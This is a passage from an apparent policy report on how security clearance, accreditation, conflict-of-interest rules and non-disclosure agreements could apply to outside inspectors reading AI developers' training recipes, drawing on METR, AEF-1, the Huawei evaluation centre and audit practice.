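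Clearing people before they are needed is a better answer. A public body could do this by putting only cleared people on its list of approved inspectors. Within the US Department of War, approving a cleared worker's transfer takes about two days.

### Security Check and Developed Vetting in Britain

In Britain, the department responsible for a post decides which clearance it requires. According to the government guidance *National security vetting* (2024), everyone starts with a baseline check of identity, right to work, employment history and unspent convictions, though this is not formally a clearance. Security Check, the clearance for regular access to SECRET material, adds a questionnaire, a credit check, a check for spent convictions and a search of the Security Service's records. Vetting officers interview the applicant only if a concern remains or the Security Service recommends it.

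Developed Vetting, for regular access to TOP SECRET material, goes much further. An investigating officer interviews the applicant at length and speaks to referees. Officials review the applicant's finances, including any shared with a spouse or partner. They also ask about private matters that somebody could use for blackmail and relationships that could exert improper influence, according to the Ministry of Defence Police's *UK Security Vetting (UKSV)*. Departments must review a Security Check within ten years and Developed Vetting within seven.

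Both levels also cover people who could do equivalent damage without routinely handling secret documents. A department could use that provision for AI inspectors, as the United States could use its category of sensitive positions. A question recorded in UK Parliament's *Lord Mandelson* (2026) lists approval with follow-up support and approval with restrictions among the possible results of Developed Vetting. Under such restrictions, Tully might be allowed to inspect the tax developer but not a company that employs her brother.

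Recent British waiting times for vetting are not public. When an MP asked for the averages in November 2025, the minister Dan Jarvis replied only that the vetting service was meeting its targets (Parallel Parliament, *Vetting*, 2025). The last detailed figures are in the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023), which gave the targets as 25 days for a Security Check and 95 for Developed Vetting, to be met in 85% of cases. In November 2022 the service finished only 54% of Developed Vetting cases on time, up from 7% that April. Jarvis says performance has since stabilised, following a recovery programme that ended in April 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, 2025).

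### Rules on foreign nationals

Only US citizens can hold a US clearance. An agency can occasionally give a foreign expert limited access, but not to Top Secret material. Dual citizenship does not by itself disqualify an American, although foreign relatives and property can count against an applicant.

A citizens-only rule would exclude many of the people best able to read a training recipe. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, traced the education of researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those working in the United States, 37% took their first degree there, 38% in China and 25% in other countries. The share without US citizenship is probably lower than the 63% who took their first degree abroad, because some have since become citizens, but the rule could plausibly exclude around half the pool. In a group of 25 qualified people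 with the same backgrounds, about the size of METR's technical staff, only nine would have a US first degree.

Britain relies more on length of residence. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, a Security Check usually requires at least two years in the country and Developed Vetting at least ten. A researcher who arrived at 22 to start a doctorate would normally have to wait until 32 for Developed Vetting. In its *Research Scientist* advertisement for a chemical and biological role that needed Developed Vetting, the institute warned that the criteria were "largely restricted to UK nationals".

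The institute avoids this problem by not requiring such a clearance for most technical jobs. It can hire people of almost any nationality, and it does not vet every role. In 2026 it recruited for a team that can compare the written reasoning of several developers' models. The AI Security Institute's advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, required the baseline check and a criminal record check, and strongly preferred candidates eligible for a counter-terrorist check. Staff at one of the best-known public evaluation bodies can therefore handle developers' confidential material with far less scrutiny than Developed Vetting.

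It may be reasonable to let foreign nationals inspect AI training without full security clearance. Developers already employ many foreign researchers, and some of them wrote the training recipes. Barring Chinese or Indian inspectors from reading code that researchers of the same nationality wrote would exclude a lot of expertise and add little security. Officials could look at each inspector's ties to a foreign government and allow enough time for checks that need records from abroad. They would still have to reserve military applications and other classified subjects for people with full clearance.

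### What a clearance leaves out

A clearance investigation covers some things that matter to a developer. Tully's debts could make her easier to bribe, and her relatives abroad could expose her to pressure. A lie on her questionnaire would be a bad sign, because the public has to believe her report. The US guidelines also count earlier breaches of client confidentiality, leaks of a company's proprietary information and broken written promises to an employer against an applicant. If investigators found that Tully had taken code from a previous job, the government could deny her a clearance for it.

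However, none of the 13 guidelines covers loyalty to a former employer in the same country or a plan to join a competitor. The closest is the guideline on outside activities, which can cover a second job at an organisation that analyses or publishes on protected technology, even a domestic one, but not the hope of a future job. The financial guideline has a similar gap. Unexplained wealth is a warning sign, but an applicant can remove the concern by showing that the money came from a legal source, so a signing bonus from an AI developer would pass easily.

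Clearance adjudicators have no reason to object when a patriotic American moves from one American company to another. The inspected developer sees the same move as a serious threat, so it needs a separate declaration of shares, former employers and discussions about new jobs. A clearance also doesn't show whether Tully can understand reward code or would report an unwelcome finding. METR and other evaluators have to use their own hiring checks to cover what the state does not.

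### How much screening reduces the risk

Suppose that 1,000 people apply to become inspectors and that 5 of them would leak if they had the chance. An unscreened team of 12 then has this chance of containing at least one leaker:

1 − (1 − 5/1,000)¹² = 1 − 0.995¹² ≈ 5.8%

Now add a background check that catches 3 of the 5 leakers and wrongly rejects 10% of the other 995 applicants. On average 895.5 honest people and 2 leakers pass. The share of leakers falls from 0.5% to about 0.22%, and the chance that a team of 12 contains one becomes:

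1 − (1 − 2/897.5)¹² ≈ 2.6%

The check cut the risk by a little over half, but it also turned away roughly 100 honest applicants to stop 3 leakers, so about 97% of the people it rejected were honest. This might be acceptable in an occupation with thousands of qualified candidates, but with the nine US-educated people in the earlier example, it would mean losing about one more.

All these inputs are invented, and the catch rate is the most doubtful. Nobody has a good estimate of how often a clearance identifies someone who would later take a secret to a rival. Since investigators don't look for that intention, 3 in 5 may well be too high. The table shows the results if the check catches only 1 of the 5 and still wrongly rejects 10% of the others, as well as the results for a smaller team.

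| Check | Chance of a leaker in a team of 12 | In a team of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 3.0% |
| Catches 1 of 5 | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| Catches 3 of 5 | 2.6% | 1.3% |

Halving the team reduces the risk almost as much as the better check does, without rejecting anyone. Anthropic's decision to admit six METR staff, kept apart from their colleagues, is therefore itself a security measure. However, a team of six may take much longer to read everything, or may miss the second set of training tasks.

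The risk also grows with the number of inspectors. If a regulator sent out twenty different teams of 12, all screened with the better check, the chance that at least one inspector would leak would be about 41%, assuming each person is an independent draw from a large pool. A regulator with a programme of that size should expect a leak at some point and prepare for one.

### The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre

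The closest precedent for having security-cleared inspectors read a company's secrets comes from telecommunications. In November 2010 Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. The centre's staff held Developed Vetting clearance but were employed by Huawei. They searched the hardware and source code of equipment used in British networks for weaknesses that a hostile state or anyone else could exploit.

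Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected in 2013 that Huawei was in effect policing itself. It wanted GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to run the centre or at least oversee it more closely. A government review that December left the staff on Huawei's payroll, partly because this made it easier for them to get code and talk to the company's engineers. But it gave GCHQ the leading role in senior appointments and recommended an oversight board. From 2014 a senior GCHQ official chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence each year and reported no major concerns.

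Although Huawei paid for the centre, the centre's findings embarrassed the company. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance that Huawei's equipment posed no unmanaged risk to national security. Its 2019 report described serious defects in Huawei's software engineering and no material progress on the problems raised a year earlier. One product contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, and some of them were old and vulnerable. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, did not blame the defects on interference by the Chinese state.

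So inspectors on a company's payroll can produce harsh findings when outsiders appoint their managers and publish the results. Huawei also had a strong reason to tolerate criticism, because it wanted to keep selling to British networks. A developer that volunteers for an AI inspection has no comparable reason to tolerate it.

It was still reasonable to doubt the arrangement, because Huawei paid the salaries, supplied the code and had a seat on the board. For years the centre also could not confirm that the code it read was the code running in the networks, because building the software from that source did not reliably reproduce the installed product. Similarly, Tully might read a clean set of training tasks but be unable to tell whether they were used to train the model. Her clearance would not help with this, and she would need records that link the files to the actual training run.

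In July 2020 the government ordered operators to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by the end of 2027. It acted mainly because new US sanctions would force Huawei to change suppliers, making its equipment much harder to assess. The centre's work had informed policy for a decade, but it could not make the equipment trustworthy.

As far as is publicly known, nobody at the centre leaked Huawei's source code. This is weak evidence, since a leak could stay hidden, but the design did remove one temptation, because staff examined only Huawei's products and did not go on to examine a competitor's. Each AI developer could have a similar dedicated centre, with a public body choosing its leaders, but the shortage of inspectors would make this hard.

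### Accrediting organisations

A security clearance is a judgment about one person. A reliable inspector can still work for a firm with insecure laptops, or for a manager who rewrites the inspector's reports to please a client. Accreditation addresses those problems by examining the organisation.

Financial audit has the strictest system. A firm that audits companies listed in the United States must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. In its application, the firm names its clients, describes its quality controls, discloses legal proceedings against it and its accountants, and agrees to cooperate with the board's investigations. The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. A firm that loses its registration can no longer audit companies listed in the United States.

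Registration does not guarantee good work. BF Borgers was registered when the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused it in May 2024 of a massive fraud affecting more than 1,500 filings. The commission barred it from auditing public companies and imposed $14 million in penalties on the firm and its owner. Registering AI inspectors would do little without the useful parts of the system, which are repeat visits and the power to end a firm's business.

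Outside finance, many inspection firms follow ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection bodies. It requires competent staff, impartial decisions, an appeals process, legally enforceable promises of confidentiality, and insurance or reserves to cover liabilities. The 2012 edition divides inspection bodies into three types. Type A bodies are independent of everyone with a stake in what they inspect, Type B bodies are separate units serving only their parent organisation, and Type C bodies belong to an interested organisation but also serve others. The Huawei centre would have struggled to qualify as Type A, however honest its staff were. An evaluator paid by a developer could still qualify, because the standard does not forbid payment by the client. A tools-only rule would therefore need its own limits on money.

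AI has accreditation too, but it is for bodies that certify how organisations manage AI. These bodies check companies against ISO/IEC 42001, which covers practices such as assigning responsibility and assessing risks. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies themselves. Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 from Schellman, an audit firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States. The certificate is evidence that Anthropic had a management system. Tully's tax developer could have an equally good system and still train a forbidden agent.

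National accreditation bodies, such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, could in principle assess organisations that inspect training recipes. No recognised scheme for this appears to exist yet, so METR and other evaluators working inside AI developers do so without accreditation for it. In 2025 the British government considered accrediting companies that check AI systems, but preferred to start with professional certification for individuals because the standards for judging companies were not ready.

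A tools-only rule would help supply such a standard because it would define what an inspector has to find. An applicant would submit its procedures, security arrangements and staff qualifications, and the accreditor's assessors would visit its offices. The assessors would also want to watch a real inspection, as they do in other industries, but this would expose a developer's training recipe to another group of outsiders.

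An accreditor could test applicants on an artificial training run instead of a real one. It could train a small model, hide forbidden tasks among the training files and give the applicant a fixed time to find them. It could also leave tempting secrets in the files and later check whether any had reached the applicant's own computers. An organisation that missed the tasks or copied the secrets would fail before it entered a developer's office.

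## Money, past employers and job talks during an inspection

An organisation that finds every task planted in an artificial training run might still be reluctant to report one it finds in a real run, because the developer funds the organisation or is about to hire one of its inspectors. Background checks and accreditation mostly miss these ties, so evaluators need separate rules on money and on past and future jobs.

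### How a tie changes a finding

A conflict of interest can soften a report without anyone writing something false. Suppose the tax developer itself approaches Joan Tully about a job in March, while she is still reading its reward code. She has to decide which files to open when there isn't time for all of them, whether to ask again for records that haven't arrived, and whether an odd set of tasks deserves a paragraph or a footnote. She could defend each choice on its own, but if they all favor the developer, the report will be milder, and she may not notice.

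METR has described something similar in its own work, though no job or payment was involved. In its Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote that it relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this affected the design of the exercise and some smaller judgments. Companies could withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their information. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim is often good editing, but anyone at METR would find it hard to be sure that tact didn't influence some of the omissions.

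Bias can affect an inspector's judgment most when the evidence is ambiguous. METR's November assessment estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR adds that much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

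If Tully owned shares in the tax developer, a regulator could respond in four ways. It could bar her from all inspections, make her sell the shares first, take her off that one inspection (recusal), or let her carry on as long as readers know about the shares (disclosure). Selling works well for shares in a listed company, but staff of a private company can often sell only when the company arranges or permits it. Selling also can't remove a conflict that comes from a friendship. Inspectors are scarce, and each recusal leaves one fewer available for that inspection.

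Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to require, but also the least effective. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate and others if it was high. Those paid for high guesses gave inflated advice, and they inflated it further when the guessers knew about the payment. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough. Guessing the value of coins is very different from reading training logs, but the result is a good reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

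### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

The main attempt at shared rules is AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs. Transluce's *Governance* page dates AEF-1, in full *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, to 4 December 2025. The standard comes with a checklist that evaluators can publish alongside their results. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were early adopters.

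AEF-1 treats control more strictly than other ties. Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to clearly disclose any potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. It must disclose shareholdings, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. It must also disclose whether any staff working on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider [the developer] or its direct competitors".

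The AI Evaluator Forum later proposed tougher terms for evaluators who work inside developers. The signatories of its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), include Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and several heads of evaluation organisations. The letter would rule out evaluators that a developer owns or governs, or that do other significant business with one. It would also rule out any payment that depends on the findings, and it calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. The signatories want developers to accept these conditions, but no law enforces them.

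Joe Bak-Coleman, a computational social scientist, thinks AEF-1 is much too weak. After he criticised the Forum's members for their ties to the AI industry, some people involved in the project pointed him to the standard. Bak-Coleman (2026) replied in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that it is about 19 pages long but has gaps that the one-page policy used by many medical journals does not.

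He objects mainly to the word "simultaneously". An evaluator can truthfully answer no to the employment question if they left the developer last month, just finished a consulting contract there, or have a job offer waiting. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks its authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman gives an example of each. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to the safety document for its GPT-4o model, then co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating the model. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR in 2025 and worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist omits his recent job at OpenAI. The most serious example is the third, an evaluator at METR who was discussing a job with Anthropic.

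This shows a weakness in AEF-1, but it doesn't show that Hewitt or Cunningham favoured OpenAI. AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts is broad enough to include a job someone left a few months ago, but the evaluator decides what is relevant. A specific question covering a fixed period would take that decision away from the organisation with the conflict.

Bak-Coleman also objects that section 2.2 covers control by the company under evaluation but not by its rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar the arrangement. Bak-Coleman accepts that the public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Even so, a tools-only inspector with such a tie would read the training recipe of a company that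 competes with one of their employer's investors, which could lead to leaks as well as bias. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

Competing interests will be hard to avoid as developers look for more evaluators. Anthropic says it is in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, some of which compete with Anthropic's own.

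Some of the other gaps involve relatives and donors. Bak-Coleman imagines a founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and sets up an evaluator with money from their father's charity, and he says that no specific question on the checklist would catch this. He also objects that donors to an evaluator can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR's funding shows how easily a donor can have a stake. Its supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment round in Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn's investment is public and he has long funded work on AI risk, so it would be unfair to assume that he wants lenient reports, but a reader of METR's assessments of Anthropic would still want to know about the investment.

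### The evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic

Bak-Coleman, citing METR's own disclosures, says that one of the evaluators on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, but the AEF-1 checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. That answer was correct, because job talks are not employment. METR therefore seems to have been open about the talks while following a standard that didn't cover them.

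The direction of any bias is hard to guess. Bak-Coleman calls the work a "pre-IPO" assessment because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A finding that AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research might please investors and alarm regulators, so an evaluator who wanted to please the company could not have been sure which number to prefer. They might still have pressed less hard over redactions to avoid annoying colleagues. Anthropic redacted a lot, so it matters how hard METR's team pressed.

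METR had a practical reason to keep the evaluator. The whole team amounted to two and a half full-time staff, so removing one full-time member would have cut its capacity by 40%. That doesn't make the decision a good precedent. In a tools-only inspection, someone in Tully's position could be the only team member who understood the reward code, and the developer might want to hire her for that reason.

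### What auditors and officials have to do

Under US audit standards, an auditor who starts discussing a job with a client must promptly tell the audit firm. The firm must then take the auditor off the audit at once and review their completed work, in case they were too trusting. METR's evaluator would have had to leave the team under this rule, and a colleague would have rechecked their part of the analysis.

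Other limits on auditors would also suit AI inspectors. The audit firm, the members of the audit team and their immediate families cannot own shares in the client. The client cannot pay a fee that depends on the result. A former employee of the client may join the audit firm but may not help audit any period when they worked for the client. An equivalent rule for AI would bar a former Anthropic researcher from inspecting training runs that took place while they worked there, but not later ones. Each year the audit firm must also tell the client's audit committee in writing about every relationship that might reasonably affect its independence.

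US federal employees who are looking for work must step aside from matters that affect a possible employer. An official who is negotiating a job with a company commits a crime by taking a substantial part in a matter in which that company has a financial interest. The ethics rules apply earlier, once an official sends a company a résumé or answers a recruiter with anything other than a refusal. If Tully were a federal employee and replied "let's talk when I've finished here", she would have to stop inspecting the tax developer. Her duty to step aside would normally end when one side turned the other down or, if she had sent a résumé, after two months without a reply.

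The federal rule has another advantage over AEF-1's question because it depends on who has money at stake, not who is under inspection. If a finding against the tax developer would directly benefit its main rival, an official discussing a job with the rival would also have to step aside. Officials must also normally stay out of specific matters involving an employer or consulting client from the past year if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, unless their agency authorises them to take part. Assuming Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025, less than a year had passed when METR began its assessment in February 2026.

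The criminal rule covers outside experts if a US agency takes them on as temporary employees, but it generally doesn't cover the staff of a private contractor. A public body that appointed people from METR to inspect a developer would therefore need to write the same duty into their contracts.

Besides the independence and public declarations of interest already described, the EU's AI Act requires that experts on its scientific panel take no instructions from anyone. The AI Office must also have procedures to prevent and manage conflicts of interest. The Act sets no minimum time since an expert's last job at a developer.

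Two leading evaluators have published much shorter policies. METR's is essentially the promise mentioned earlier, to remove conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) commits Apollo Research to removing anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation. Apollo's published details do not mention former employers or job talks, though a job offer could count as a financial interest on a broad reading.

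| Rules | Shares in the inspected company | Recent job there | Job talks during the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Disclosure | Outside the employment question; general duty to disclose may apply | Outside the employment question; general duty to disclose may apply |
| METR | Mitigation, or disclosure in the report | Same general rule | Same general rule; METR disclosed the 2026 talks |
| Apollo Research | Recusal | Not specified publicly | Not specified publicly |
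| EU scientific panel | Independence required; public declaration | Independence required; no fixed period in the Act | Independence required; AI Office manages conflicts |
| US auditors of listed companies | Prohibited for the firm and the audit team | No auditing of a period in which the person worked for the client | Report at once, leave the audit, firm reviews past work |
| US federal employees | Recusal or sale, apart from small holdings | Normally one year's recusal if impartiality is in doubt | Recusal, with criminal penalties once negotiations begin |

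The audit version looks best for a tools-only rule. Tully would report the recruiter's message the day it arrived and leave the inspection unless she turned the recruiter down. A second inspector would reread whatever she had covered since the last day it was certain she had not been approached. The rule could also forbid a developer from approaching inspectors about jobs while they are on its premises, because it could otherwise remove its most capable inspector by offering her one.

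### When the inspected company pays

Apollo Research argues that evaluators should earn a fair market rate, as professionals in established industries do, and it generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay that rate. It refuses any fee that depends on the outcome and does not also take grants or investments from those companies. METR refuses payment from the companies it evaluates, but it uses free model access for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations, so a developer would still hurt METR by withdrawing that access.

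Banning fees that depend on the outcome removes only the crudest incentive, because the evaluator still wants the next contract. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a developer and thinks a harsh report would raise its chance of losing that work by 20 percentage points. A harsh report would then cost it an expected 0.2 × $2 million, or $400,000 a year. If the evaluator also earns $50 million a year from other business that depends on the same developer's goodwill, and that business faces the same added risk, the expected cost rises to 0.2 × $52 million, or $10.4 million a year.

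Anthropic's contract with Accenture has this second feature. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it earns money by helping clients adopt AI. A finding that Claude was unsafe would reflect badly on a product that Accenture has built into its business. Accenture has some bargaining power because Anthropic would not want to lose such a large customer, but Accenture could use that power to get better prices as easily as better access.

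The Forum's open letter came out on 18 September, the day Anthropic announced the contract. On a plain reading, the letter's condition against other significant business with a developer would exclude Accenture but not necessarily Apollo, whose income from a developer could come entirely from evaluation.

Anthropic agrees that this is the wrong way to pay for inspection. As Stanciuc notes, Anthropic said in the announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources and that neither exists yet. This could be read as unusual candour or as a convenient excuse. Anthropic could have put the same money into an independently managed trust, although setting one up would have taken time.

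Several groups have proposed ways to separate the payment from the developer:

- Tech Policy Press published a plan for leading developers to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum, which is the developers' own association.
- Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a body that would both accredit evaluators and fund them, because safety claims now rest on the companies' own tests or on vendors that the companies select.
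- *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that the law make companies pay for evaluations without letting them choose the evaluator or influence the result.

The voluntary fund would be the quickest to start but also the easiest for developers to abandon, and it would give them a shared interest in keeping a persistent critic off the list. A compulsory levy handles both problems better. The United States already funds its audit regulator this way, charging listed companies according to their size. A tools-only regulator could collect a similar fee from every developer above a certain size and assign the inspectors itself. Funding inspections from general taxation would also separate the inspector from the developer, but the budget would then depend on the politicians in office.

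Lawmakers have so far tended to let developers choose their own auditors. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, cite an Illinois measure, SB 315, that requires large developers to retain a third party each year to audit their compliance with its safety requirements. A company that retains an auditor normally also selects and pays it. Charnock and colleagues recommend settling the terms for the evaluator's independence, access and legal protection before an assessment begins. That would at least stop a developer from renegotiating those terms after seeing what the assessment was likely to find.

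### Hiring people from developers

METR has recruited from several of the companies it assesses. Joe Benton came from Anthropic, Josh Engels from Google DeepMind and Cunningham from OpenAI. People like them are valuable because they know how training runs work inside a developer. A former employee of the tax developer might know that engineers kept a second set of training tasks in a separate folder, while Tully could spend a month reading the first set without suspecting that another existed.

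An inspector who used to work for an AI developer also knows its secrets. Suppose a former Google employee inspects OpenAI and recognises a training method that Google tried and dropped. Their confidentiality agreement with Google may forbid them to tell their fellow inspectors why the method worries them, and just asking about it might give OpenAI a useful hint. If an inspector used to work for the company under inspection, their old contract may forbid them to use what they remember. Developers should have to waive that restriction for inspections so that former employees can tell their colleagues where to look.

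Shares can be worth more than several years of an evaluator's salary, and a former employee who keeps them gains when the developer's value rises. Anthropic's condition on shareholdings would require its own former staff to sell their shares before inspecting it. Shares can also give a former employer leverage over an evaluator. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take back shares that departing staff had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it, and said it had never taken anyone's shares back. An evaluator who had left OpenAI on those terms would have found it hard to publish a harsh report on the company.

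Recusal can handle conflicts from former jobs without losing many inspectors if an organisation hires from several developers. METR could keep Benton off inspections of Anthropic, Engels off Google and Cunningham off OpenAI, and each inspection would lose only one of the three. Recusal fails if most of the recruits come from the same company, and it also removes inside knowledge from the inspections where it is most useful. A compromise would let former employees brief the inspectors on what to look for but keep them away from the findings.

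### Gyges's case against METR

An inspector who sells shares in a company may still have friends there, and the most forceful attack on METR's independence is about such friendships. In September 2026, shortly after Anthropic's chief executive named METR as an example of an embedded evaluator, Gyges argued that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted. Gyges also said that proposing METR for this role looked like an attempt to evade oversight.

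US practice supports the comparison with accountants. In 2016 the Securities and Exchange Commission made Ernst & Young pay $9.3 million because two audit partners had become too close to clients. One had a romantic relationship with a client's chief accounting officer, and the other had spent heavily on travel and entertainment with a client's finance chief. Ordinary friendship is less clear-cut. The general test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgment, and the social ties that METR acknowledges would at least need to be judged by a similar test.

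METR's published work on Anthropic does not suggest that the company has captured it. METR (2026) concluded in May that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a small and imprecise staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by mid-July. However, the November review also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, as METR's review of the misalignment section had done. These reviews therefore show that METR will criticise Anthropic's reasoning, but not whether it would contradict the company on the most important point, the level of catastrophic risk. Gyges's claim that METR lacks formal independence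 is stronger than any claim that its findings are wrong.

Rules on shares and job talks will not settle this dispute, because some of the ties are shared beliefs. Many people at both METR and Anthropic worry about losing control of AI, which could make METR too trusting of Anthropic or too quick to see danger. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes financial conflicts as manageable through disclosure and recusal, but political and ideological ones as harder to identify and contain.

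The AI Evaluator Forum letter suggests that developers embed several organisations with different viewpoints and let them publish their disagreements. Under a tools-only rule, a second team from outside METR's circle could read the same reward code and reach its own view of the tax-filing tasks. Adding that team would also double the number of outsiders who knew the recipe, and so nearly double the risk of a leak. A regulator could limit the extra risk by giving the second team only the disputed files.

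## Non-disclosure duties and daily handling of secrets

Joan Tully signs a non-disclosure agreement before she opens the tax developer's reward code. If she works for a government, a secrecy law also binds her. A standard commercial agreement could forbid her to report the violation she is looking for, so the wording matters to the public as well as to the developer.

### The agreement, clause by clause

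OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. They date from November 2025, a year before OpenAI let in embedded evaluators, but they are a good example of what a developer asks for when it writes the terms itself. Suppose Tully signed the same terms with the tax developer.

The definition of confidential information covers any knowledge of the company's business, technology or research that the assessor gains through the work, as well as the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement. Tully's discovery that a tenth of the training tasks reward the model for filing returns alone would therefore be the developer's confidential information. She also couldn't tell the public what the agreement required her to keep secret. An agreement under a tools-only rule would have to exclude from the definition whether the developer broke the rule and the conditions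 under which the inspector worked.

Information is not confidential if it is already public, if someone else lawfully supplies it, or if the assessor can prove they already knew it. If, in her last job, Tully had worked out a similar way of crediting partial progress, she would need records to show it, so it might be wise for her to leave a dated, sealed note of what she knew with a lawyer before her first day. One excerpt also exempts ideas that the assessor's colleagues develop independently, provided they never had access to the secrets. An evaluator therefore has both a legal and a practical reason to keep inspectors apart from its other researchers and to record who saw what.

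The clause lets the assessor use the information only to perform services for OpenAI. Because it bans use as well as disclosure, Tully would break it by suggesting the reward method to her new team in November, even if she never mentioned where the method came from. But the clause would also prohibit conduct that the public wants, such as sending a finding to a regulator or checking for a similar set of hidden tasks at the next company, because neither is a service to OpenAI. A tools-only agreement should define the permitted purpose as checking compliance and name the public body that receives the findings.

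The publication clause requires written approval in advance and treats all output from an unreleased model as confidential. If the tax developer only ever used its agent internally, the agent's output would stay confidential indefinitely. OpenAI's 2026 agreements are less strict about approval, but Transluce still can't publish results about models that are only used internally.

Ordinary information stays confidential for two years after the developer discloses it, while a trade secret stays confidential for as long as it remains a trade secret. Tully could discuss the developer's staffing plans two years after she saw them. The reward method might stay protected for six months or ten years, and she would have to judge when outsiders had generally learned it. A fixed limit for trade secrets would be easier to obey, but developers would resist it because some US courts have treated an expired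 agreement as a sign that the owner had stopped protecting the secret. A workable alternative is to require the developer to tell her, whenever she asks, whether it still claims the secret.

Such agreements usually also require the recipient to return or destroy all documents at the end and to confirm this in writing. Tully would hand back her notes, including her count of the tax-filing tasks, and if the developer disputed the count in July, she would have no evidence to support it. US auditors must keep their working papers for seven years so that others can check their work. Nobody would want an evaluator to keep reward code on file for that long, so the public body could hold a sealed copy of the evidence.

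Residual knowledge is harder to cover in a contract. Some technology companies' agreements contain a "residuals" clause, which lets the recipient use whatever they retain in unaided memory, unless they memorised it on purpose. With that clause, Tully's suggestion in November would probably be lawful, and the agreement would protect very little of what Apollo calls concentrated secrets. Without it, the agreement forbids her to use ideas she can't forget and may not recognise as someone else's. US courts generally let people take their general skill from one job to the next, but the boundary between skill and secret is vague.

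At the end of the inspection, the developer and Tully could reduce the vagueness by agreeing on a short list of the specific secrets she saw. She would know what to avoid, and the developer would have evidence that she knew. The list would summarize the developer's best ideas, so a lawyer or the public body should keep it.

### When the law requires or protects disclosure

OpenAI's terms allow an assessor to disclose information when a law or court order requires it. The assessor must first make reasonable efforts to limit the disclosure and get confidential treatment for it, and must let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. If a court demanded Tully's notes, she could hand them over once the developer had had its chance to argue for sealing them, but she could not volunteer them. A tools-only law could solve most of this problem by obliging inspectors to report violations to the public body,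 because their reports would then be disclosures required by law.

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from trade secret claims if they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employer that does not mention this immunity in its confidentiality agreements with staff, contractors and consultants loses the right to claim extra damages and legal fees from them. A developer might still try to sue for breach of contract, so the agreement should contain its own exception for reports to the authorities.

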